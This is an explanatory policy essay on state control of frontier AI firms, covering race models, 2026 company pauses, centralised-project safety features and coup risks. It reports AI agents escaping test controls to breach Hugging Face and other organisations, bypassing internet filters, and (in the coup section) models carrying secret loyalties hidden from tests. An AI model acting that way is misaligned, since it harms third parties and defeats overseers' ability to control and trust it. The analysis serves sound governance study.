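# State control over AI firms: whether it makes AI safer, and how government leverage differs across political systems

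## What state control, leverage and safety mean

State control over AI firms is a government's ability to decide, not just advise on, how a company builds, releases or uses an AI model. Control comes in degrees, and a government can have a lot of it without owning any shares. The companies discussed here are mostly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. China also has frontier developers, most of them private or nearly so.

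State control over AI firms, until recently a subject for scenario writers, became ordinary news in 2026. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over military uses of the company's model Claude, and a few months later the US government temporarily restricted access to another Anthropic model, Fable 5. In September the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI with President Trump. The accord is voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes, and deals largely with auditors who would assess safety.

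Supporters of state power over AI firms hope it will restrain companies that are racing one another, while critics fear that a government will race harder or use the models against its own citizens. Both camps tend to treat "control" and "safety" as if each were one thing. They also confuse control with leverage, which is what a government can do to a developer, or withhold from it, to get its way, whether or not the law gives it formal authority. For example, a ministry that threatens to cancel a large contract has leverage even if it has no legal power over the company's models.

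### A ladder of control

In 2024 the AI governance researchers Cheng and Katzke gave the name "soft nationalization" to the gradual growth of government control over privately owned AI firms through many separate policy tools. They expected the US government to try one tool after another as its security worries grew. They argued against the popular idea that it would gather the laboratories into a new Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, because they thought such a takeover was legally and practically unlikely. The term doesn't specify how much control is enough to count, since nearly every industry reports to some regulator and reporting alone isn't normally called soft nationalization.

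*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, lists the tools in the order a state would use them. The state starts by gaining visibility, then moves to conditional permission and then operational integration. It considers taking a company over only if those measures fall short or a crisis intervenes.

Visibility means that the state can see what developers are doing. A developer reports a large training run or a serious incident, or submits to pre-release testing, in which a government or an outside body examines a model before the public can use it. President Biden's executive order of 2023 made developers of powerful models hand over safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders for national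 defence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes this reporting requirement as the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI development. The next administration overturned it. President Trump's own order of June 2026 rejects licensing and offers developers a voluntary 30-day channel for giving the government access to a model before release. The Cairo Review's essay calls the result "state access without formal state control", which seems right. Visibility alone is the lowest level of state involvement, and control begins only when what the government finds can change what the company does.

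At the level of conditional permission, the state has a say over release. Fable 5 is the nearest American case. The government believed it had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the problem was limited and did not justify a broad restriction, but the restriction took effect anyway. No federal law yet sets up a standing system for such decisions, but there are many proposals. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. It also warns against overly broad powers, to which Anthropic itself would be subject. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and asked for a federal power to halt development temporarily, as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. *Policy can still work on short timelines*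 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report for California's governor whose proposals would let the state order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself.

A government that wants a say over an open-weight model needs it before the developer publishes the weights, which are the model's trained parameters. Once they are published, anyone can run or alter the model, and nobody can recall it.

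Operational integration makes the company part of the state's own operations, through classified development work, secure facilities, or government priority over chips and electricity. Anthropic had put Claude into classified environments before its dispute with the Pentagon, and according to the Cairo Review's essay it has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service. A priority order under the Defense Production Act would also belong at this level, since the government would decide whose work a developer does first. The 2023 order used the Act only to collect information.

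Ownership is the highest level of state control. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported in June that Washington might buy stakes in AI firms. The government already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published on Schneier on Security, goes further and proposes turning the two companies into government agencies that produce AI as a public good.

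The ladder is an imperfect image because governments do not have to climb it in order. The US government intervened over Fable 5 without a settled procedure for examining models. It could also buy shares in a developer without learning anything about what that developer is training.

### Why ownership and control come apart

A government could limit what private AI companies do by controlling their access to computer chips, without taking ownership of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would get the most advanced chips first, and perhaps at some point exclusively. Other licensed organisations would receive the chips once the partnership had trained its own model on them. No law would forbid a private company to train a frontier model, but it wouldn't have the hardware. *Safety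 Features for a Centralised AGI Project* similarly notes that a government which monopolised the necessary computing power could create a de facto ban on frontier training outside its own project.

Governments have reasons to influence AI firms without seizing them. Seizing a large American developer would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that courts would take a long time to settle, and the developer's cloud contracts and energy deals would complicate a takeover further. China has far more power to compel firms, but according to an essay in the Cairo Review, it also has little need to seize them, because it can steer private laboratories through registration rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power. The essay also warns that a takeover might drive away the engineers those laboratories depend on.

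*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares AI with nuclear technology, which the US government ran directly from the start and later opened to private firms under strict rules. The paper predicts that government will also come to control the strategic uses of AI, though by a different route and without claiming to own the underlying mathematics. If that is correct, counting state-owned AI firms would be a poor way to measure state control.

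Political arguments often treat central management of AI and state ownership as the same thing. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes both as versions of an old demand that it says accompanies every major technological revolution. A defender of free markets may well object to both equally, but they differ in what they can do for safety. A government with a veto over releases can stop a dangerous model from being released, while one that owns shares may get only a dividend.

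### Four things called safety

Officials and companies use the word "safety" for at least four aims.

Protection against mass harm from AI, which may be called catastrophic safety, has two aims. One is to prevent misuse, where a person uses a model to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The other is to prevent loss of control, where the system itself acts in ways its makers did not intend and cannot stop. Loss of control is no longer purely theoretical, as AP describes frontier models that have "gone rogue with unauthorized cyberattacks". The two aims call for different work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) ties misuse to the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. It ties loss of control to how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back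 when something looks wrong.

The security of model weights is a separate aim, although it serves both of the others. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring and remove its safeguards. In its framework, Anthropic gives the subject its own heading and asks developers to guard against insiders as well as outsiders. It is hard to establish how secure weights are now. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies.

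Content control means rules on what a model may say, including political censorship. Some governments also count this as safety, but it need not be connected to the other three aims. For example, a model can refuse every question about a massacre it is barred from discussing and still explain how to culture a pathogen.

A measure that helps with one of these aims can do nothing for another, or set it back. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare several futures, including a US national project, in which the government races to build advanced AI, and a light-touch world much like the present one. They rate the risk of misuse as high in the light-touch world and low under the national project, where a central body can impose safeguards and dangerous capabilities spread less. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both. The risks of war and of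 a harmful lock-in, such as a lasting authoritarian regime, rise from middling in the light-touch world to high under the national project. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a worldwide halt, and their ratings are judgements rather than measurements. But their reasoning about misuse doesn't depend on sharing their pessimism, because keeping a model in one secure place keeps criminals away from it without changing what it was trained to do.

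Secrecy creates a sharper conflict between preventing theft and preventing loss of control. If a government moves frontier work into a classified facility, the weights become harder to steal, but most of the outside researchers who might have noticed the model misbehaving can no longer examine it. This weakens one of the checks on loss of control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects much higher information security from its allied project, but concedes that the project would concentrate frontier development, from perhaps four efforts to perhaps one. There would then be no rival effort to reveal a mistake in the remaining effort's training methods.

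A measure can both help and hinder the same aim. Restricting an American model makes it harder to misuse. According to the Cairo Review's essay, the restriction also makes Chinese open-weight models more attractive to foreign governments and businesses, which can run them without fear that Washington will cut them off. If enough users switch, more of the world's AI use moves to systems that no government can withdraw.

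### Authority, capacity and will

A government may have a lot of control over AI firms without making anyone safer. The effect on safety depends partly on whether the government is allowed to act, knows enough to act well, and wants safety.

Authority is a legal matter, and in the United States it is unsettled. The Fable 5 episode left it unclear who could decide whether a frontier model should be released, delayed or modified. According to the Cairo Review, officials, cloud companies and developers improvised a procedure. As of December 2026, AP found no consensus in Congress about which ideas might become law. Even if Congress agreed, it would face a president hostile to binding rules. Wiblin notes that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives, far more than the Democrats won in November.

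Capacity depends on people, access and technical knowledge, which a statute alone does not supply. An agency that lacks them could hold every power on the ladder and use those powers with only partial knowledge of the models. Public reports suggest that in the Fable 5 case the US government was warned by Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, rather than by its own testers. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP that as models grow more powerful, it becomes harder to understand why they act as they do. If Wiblin's suspicion about stolen weights is right, the Chinese government has more extensive access to American frontier models than the American government has.

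Will is the hardest of the three to observe because governments seldom announce that they don't care about safety. They do, however, reveal how they rank their priorities. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry and resisted anything that might slow it down, and his June order sets cybersecurity alongside American dominance in AI. Hashim and colleagues grant that the executive branch can move very fast but consider it too capricious to rely on. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on countries that depend on foreign AI, also separates a state's willingness to withdraw access to frontier models from its practical means of doing so. This distinction matters because new laws and bigger budgets can give a government authority and capacity without changing its priorities.

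### Three hard cases

A state can control a company through leverage alone, without legal authority. It has this control if the company would follow officials' informal requests even when it thought them foolish, because it fears for its contracts or permits. If the company complies only because it happens to agree, officials have influence but not control. American practice may be drifting toward control through leverage. The Cairo Review's essay mentions reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to their advanced models and steady consultation before big launches, whether or not any rule requires it. Outsiders will find such an arrangement hard to judge for safety, since informal requests leave no published standard and no order that a court could review.

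A state investment fund that holds a fifth of a developer in non-voting shares has almost no control over it, because the fund cannot block a release, appoint a director or demand a test. A golden share, which is a small holding with special rights such as a veto or a board seat, could give the state more control than that entire fifth. The fund's shares may still matter indirectly, because a treasury that profits when the company grows has a reason to be lenient with it. This would make the state less willing to use its powers over the company, though the powers themselves would not change.

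A final hypothetical case is a censor who must approve every chatbot before launch and tests each one on thousands of political questions, but never checks whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. By the definition used here, this is strong state control, well up the ladder at conditional permission. The censor has authority, and has the capacity to test for political content. The approval does nothing for catastrophic safety, and could do some harm if the public assumed it covered catastrophic risks. The censor could still start testing for biological risk next month, using the existing power to refuse approval, whereas a government with excellent biologists but no say over release would first have to acquire that power.

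## The argument that state authority makes AI safer

The case for giving a government power over AI firms rests on five claims. People rarely state them together, and some have much better support than others.

1. Competing firms spend too little on safety.
2. A state bears more of the harm from an AI disaster than a firm does, so it gives that harm more weight.
3. Only a state can bind every firm at once.
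4. A state can learn enough about AI models to act well.
5. A state that has this power will use it for safety.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Even if the first four are true, a government could still make AI less safe because it wants the most capable model as soon as possible.

### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

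A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of an equally safe rival is worth s × e to it. The trim also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop trimming when the gain, εse/µ, equals the cost, ε/n. This gives

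s = µ/(en), and a disaster risk of 1 − µ/(en),

as long as µ is smaller than en. If µ is larger, skill matters so much more than corner-cutting that every team chooses total safety.

With µ and e both set to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. Teams cut corners because a careful team loses to a careless one, even though every team gets nothing if there is a disaster. This happens in the model without any team pushing harm onto outsiders.

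Adding teams increases the danger when teams know nothing about capabilities or when everyone's capability is public. If each team knows only its own capability, the effect depends on µ. More teams still increase the danger when µ is low, but they can reduce it when µ is high, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom wins against a large field. At µ = 10 and e = 1, the model's formula gives a risk of about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

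A state can change several of these quantities. It can merge the teams, and a team with no rival has no reason to give up any safety. It can also leave the teams separate and set a minimum s. The case for testing is less clear, because Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is always safest when capabilities are unknown. With two teams and µ and e at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once everyone's capability is public. A government that published how capable each company's models were could therefore make the race more dangerous unless it also enforced a safety minimum.

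A government that merges its own companies into one project also does not reduce the risk if enmity between that project and its foreign rival is twice as high as it was between the companies. In the simplest case, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of competitors, so four companies with an enmity of 0.5 are exactly as dangerous as two national projects with an enmity of 1.

The model assumes a single race with one winner and leaves out a great deal, including customers and safety work that also improves the product. Its percentages aren't forecasts, but it shows how a race can produce too little safety even when everyone in it dreads a disaster.

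### What the firms did in 2026 without compulsion

The clearest evidence for Armstrong and colleagues' model came in February, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Since 2023 the policy had set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability, and it implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped the pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who doubted "that it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to the new policy, if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is very close to what the model predicts.

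Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave other reasons: slow government action, an anti-regulatory political climate, and capability thresholds that turned out to be hard to apply. It would also have later needed some safeguards that one company could not put in place alone. It cited a RAND report which found that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the security services.

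Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, though he grants that readers could easily take the policy for a binding promise. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

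Competition did not push safety spending to zero either. Anthropic built classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 it turned on the stricter set of safeguards that includes them, at what it calls reasonable cost. Version 3.0 of its framework kept those safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023.

The worst incident of the year came in July, when OpenAI's models, during internal cybersecurity tests, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and then the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the attack mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in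 August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test took part.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report, and told the public the next day (OpenAI, 2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* dates the behaviour behind the attack to more than two months before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also breached three real organisations, during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

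It is hard to say whether this was underspending. Companies miss warnings because they rush, but also because the warnings are hard to interpret, and a government laboratory might have missed the same ones.

Both companies then stopped work that mattered to them. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

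On 20 September another OpenAI agent bypassed the company's internet filters. OpenAI responded by pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Within days it had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

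No law required any of this, and shelving a flagship model is expensive, so competing firms do sometimes slow down. But the two companies made their best-documented stops after something had already gone wrong, and they chose the terms themselves. Agents that break loose also hurt the company that runs them, by attacking its network and, in OpenAI's case, prompting a Senate investigation. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of how firms would respond to harms that fall mostly on strangers, although Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers suggest that firms will spend something to prevent those too. The firms' record supports a modest version of the premise. They spend on safety and stop after a scare, but Anthropic, which had come closest to promising in advance that it would stop alone, withdrew that promise.

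### Who bears the harm

Another argument is that a state has more incentive than a firm to pay for precautions, because it would bear more of the harm. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion harm by 0.1 percentage points, for an expected gain of $100 million. A state that bears all of the harm would buy the precaution, but a firm that bears 10% of it would not, because the firm's expected gain is only $10 million.

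The 10% isn't far-fetched. A company worth $10 billion can't lose more than $10 billion, however much damage it does.

Now suppose that half the harm would fall on other countries, and that waiting for the precaution would reduce the state's lead over a rival. The state's expected gain from the precaution is then $50 million. If it values the lost lead at $60 million, it declines, even if the firm pays for the precaution. If the state also has to pay the precaution's $50 million price, its costs come to $110 million. It would then decline even if it bore all of the harm, because its expected gain would be $100 million.

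The premise is true, since a state almost always bears more of the harm from a disaster than a firm does. But this makes a state more careful only if it doesn't also have more to gain from speed. A company competing for customers may lose a product cycle by waiting, while a government may believe that waiting puts its military position at risk.

State control isn't the only remedy in this example. The firm would buy the precaution if it expected to pay for more than half of the harm, and liability law or compulsory insurance could raise its share without giving officials any say over models. This works less well for the largest disasters, because the firm could go bankrupt before paying for all the harm, and nobody would be left to sue if humanity went extinct.

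The interests of a state also differ from those of the people who run it. A minister who delays a model loses political support this year, while the disaster she prevented never appears in the statistics.

### Binding every firm at once

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one firm's restraint achieves compared with a rule for all firms. In its model, three firms race through a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. This research brings the prize closer, but a slower pace gives safety knowledge more time to build up.

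The companies go too fast for two reasons. Each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because its rivals bear the rest. Each company also improves its odds of winning the market by arriving early.

| | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows to the coordinated pace | – | 57% |
| A common rule slows all three, but by 12 months at most | 30 months | 47% |
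| A common rule slows all three, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

When one company slows down alone, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50% to 35%. The company's restraint achieves 27% of what it would if a common rule held every company to the same restraint. This gives some support to Anthropic's view that pausing alone accomplishes little, though 27% of a large reduction is not negligible.

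The 75% in the first row is an assumption that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the figure is 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. The contest for the market then explains 44% of the gap between racing and a common rule, compared with 65% in the 75% case. Both shares are averages over the two possible orders of removing the two forces. Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and it is best read as an account of how the mechanism works.

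One result is a problem for proposals that the state regulate safety effort but not speed. If every company has to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the companies race harder, and the risk falls only from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety requirement and a common speed rule, it falls to about 4%.

Gan sets the common rule at the level that maximises the companies' own joint payoff, so in his model they would be better off bound by it. That helps explain why executives sometimes ask for regulation. An agreement among themselves to slow down wouldn't hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again. Such an agreement might also raise antitrust problems that only a government can settle.

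In some conditions, no state or other body has to bind AI firms to safe development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a simple race in which players are either always safe or always unsafe. If the maximum risk of disaster from unsafe play is below 51.5%, the only stable outcome is that everyone plays unsafe. Above 92.1%, everyone plays safe. Between those figures, both outcomes are stable and each player's choice depends on what it expects of the other, so a trusted inspector who could vouch for everyone might be enough. Below 51.5%, where most people would place today's models, the players would need penalties to make them play safe.

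Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace without any rule if they all published their research findings immediately, because none could get ahead. He says real publication falls short of this because companies delay releases and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what is published. His model also covers only the danger of AI escaping control, so it leaves out the danger from criminals who read the findings.

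For now the state looks like the most plausible enforcer, and the industry is small enough to make enforcement practical. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that frontier governance could concentrate on the world's five to ten biggest companies. It also finds that the supply chain for advanced chips is more concentrated than the one for nuclear materials. But a government's law binds only the companies within its reach, so a company abroad can keep racing unless its own government joins in.

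### What a state can learn

Until recently, governments learned about a new frontier model when the company announced it, or earlier if the company chose to tell them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how a state could find out sooner. At first, companies would give notice of large training runs. Later, they would have to submit a risk assessment before starting one, and eventually a regulator might have to approve the run in advance, as regulators do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Auditors could check data centres for undeclared runs by sending cryptographic challenges to random chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be running something its owner hasn't reported. Auditors could do this check without seeing the work itself.

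With these measures, a government would know that a model exists and roughly how large it is. It is harder to determine whether the model is dangerous, and the companies themselves often can't. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish. A government with complete access to Anthropic would face the same uncertainty.

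A state can give investigators the power to examine what a company would prefer they didn't. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The behaviour had begun in May. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the narrow brief, since the two groups still produced 91 pages, but an investigator with legal powers would not have needed its permission to look at earlier events.

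Compulsory access could also correct a bad incentive. Williams and Freund note that under Anthropic's old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it. A law that relied on companies to declare when their own models had crossed a threshold would create the same incentive. The state would need enough testers of its own to keep up.

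### A government project with safety features

Some people would go beyond regulation and have the government build the most advanced AI itself. This would solve the problem of getting domestic firms to follow rules, since there would be only one project, and it would give the state direct access to the models.

Futurism quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying it had long seemed to him that it "might be better" if building artificial general intelligence (AGI) were a government project, though this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Futurism presents the remark as a sign that he expects nationalisation in the long term, but in the quoted words he neither predicts it nor asks for it.

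Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a firmer prediction in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. His case is largely about security and beating China, but he also argues that a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to take safety precautions. Barnett and Scher, who drew on his account for their national-project scenario, considered such a project unacceptably dangerous.

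Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no side on whether such a project is likely or wise. She asks what would make one less dangerous, and proposes seven features:

- Technical teams report to the leadership on a regular schedule, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous capability. Staff can dissent anonymously through a representative.
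- Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, with more senior approval needed the longer the halt lasts. The president can order one too. Before each major stage the team must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going on is safe.
- A civilian board of technical experts, with powers granted by Congress, can refuse to let the project proceed. Passing a major stage takes a supermajority.
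- Internal auditors examine how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates how large the risk is.
- A geopolitics division tracks rival countries and plans for crises, including a coup by people inside the project. It stays apart from the builders, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.
- A verification project develops ways to check whether countries are keeping to an agreement that limits AI.
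- A plan for automated research limits how much authority AI systems get and how far they may speed up the work.

She based the features partly on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She doesn't say how many experts she interviewed or how she chose them, so the list is best read as one informed proposal rather than a consensus.

Many of the details come from older institutions. The emergency reporting channel is modeled on a US intelligence system that, in its first year, cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. The right to halt a run resembles the right of any worker on a Toyota production line to stop the line by pulling a cord.

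Much of this wouldn't require a government project. A law could order private companies to protect dissenters, separate their auditors from their managers, and let junior staff stop a training run. For Hastings-Woodhouse, the advantage of centralisation is a single set of thresholds for pausing, which no careless competitor can undercut.

The features would also slow the project down, perhaps for a long time. Nobody yet knows how to write a sound safety case for models far more capable than today's, and she concludes that pauses would probably be necessary. This is in tension with the usual reason for starting such a project, which is to win a race. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A government with that goal would have to accept a board of experts with the power to delay the project.

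### Whether the state wants safety

In September 2026, firms and the state reversed the roles they have in this argument. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation three days earlier.

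President Trump refused, saying within two days of the essay that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as Axios reported. Later in the month he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He signed the White House accord with the companies the same day, but Gan points out that it sets no limit on speed.

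The companies' position deserves some suspicion. A company risks little by asking for a slowdown that the government has already ruled out, and Anthropic committed itself only to the part of Amodei's plan that didn't require it to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down at all, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. But Anthropic has since asked for more than it did in the spring, when Williams and Freund complained that it wasn't pushing for regulation as hard as its own reasoning required. In November, Amodei asked for a federal power to halt development, which would have applied to his own company.

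The administration had acted against a particular misuse risk that summer, when it restricted Fable 5 over a suspected hole in the model's safeguards, but it was unwilling to slow the industry as a whole. That is a problem for the argument, because slowing every firm at once is something a state can do that a single firm can't. Other governments, including the next American one, may choose differently, but a power created for a cautious president passes to later presidents, who may be less cautious. The risk that a government would abuse that power, or use it to race other states, is a separate objection.

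Governments may also want safety to different degrees. One might agree to slow development but refuse to wait more than a year. In Gan's model, a shared rule with a one-year limit on delay leaves the risk of catastrophe at 47%.

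## How state control could make AI more dangerous

Government power over AI firms may fail to make anyone safer because officials don't want to slow down. It could also help a small group seize power, turn a race among companies into a race among states, hide mistakes from people who would have spotted them, or leave everyone depending on one team's judgement. These dangers can occur separately. For example, a government that licenses a dozen competing companies concentrates little power, but it could still classify everything it learns about their models.

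### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Anyone who wants to take over a country by force needs help from many people, and soldiers, civil servants and technicians can all refuse an order or warn someone about it. The plotters in the Soviet coup of August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within days.

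*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check. The report, written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers systems better than the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. It describes three routes to a coup.

1. A leader replaces people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Armed forces would normally be wary of machines that put one person's orders first, but fear of a rival could hurry them into it. The law may still forbid a coup, but the leader no longer needs anyone who would insist on the law.
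2. Someone who controls training gives a model a secret loyalty, which it hides during tests. If that model helps to build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on, until an army or another powerful institution deploys a system that has it.
3. A few officials or executives keep the best model to themselves, perhaps on security grounds, and use it to plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone else can respond. Davidson and colleagues think this advantage could grow quickly once AI does most AI research. They list government centralisation among the things that could put it in fewer hands.

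The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that at least one of them will refuse or expose it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 5% chance of doing so, independently of the others. Everyone would go along with the plot about 8% of the time if it needed 50 people, and about 77% of the time if it needed five. Real plotters choose one another carefully, so the true figures would differ, but smaller plots would still be less likely to be refused or exposed.

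None of these routes requires state control. Davidson and colleagues count company leaders among the possible plotters, alongside heads of state and military officials. An executive is better placed than a president to plant a secret loyalty, because a president would need the lab's staff to do it. Keeping AI private therefore moves some of the danger to executives.

As long as AI companies are independent of the state, the executives who control training and the president who commands the army need each other's cooperation, and either side can refuse. Anthropic refused when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude without the company's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If the state also runs the training, one chain of command controls both the training and the army.

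Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes a similar point about merging the West's AI efforts. Western projects will work closely with the US government however many there are, but because there is only one president, a single project would probably be more closely integrated with the government than any one of several. A merger would also remove rivals with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would weaken the commercial pressure to sell the best models, and those sales give the rest of society tools nearly as good as the developer's own.

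The number of independent groups that must agree matters more than whether the owner is public or private. A licensing agency that answers to Congress adds one such group, while a takeover that puts the laboratories under the president removes several.

Safeguards could reduce the danger under either arrangement. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, audit them for secret loyalties, and share the best systems with several independent bodies. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Forethought doubts that such checks would hold inside a single project, because they would be policies that a very powerful project could drop. A company can't abandon competition as easily, because it has to satisfy customers and keep up with rivals.

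The argument becomes stronger if a government asks for models that obey one office, or lets only a handful of officials use its most capable system. It becomes weaker if armed forces deploy systems that refuse unlawful orders from any rank, or if auditors can reliably find loyalties that testers have planted in a model.

### From racing companies to racing governments

A government may stop its own companies from racing one another so that it can race another government. In the previous section's race model, a domestic merger does not improve safety if the remaining rivals are hostile enough to each other.

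Whether a merger would make the United States and China race harder depends largely on the size of the American lead. Forethought points out that speeding up could reduce racing. If one American project pooled the West's computing power and pulled far ahead, it could slow down later, when the most dangerous systems arrived, without losing its lead.

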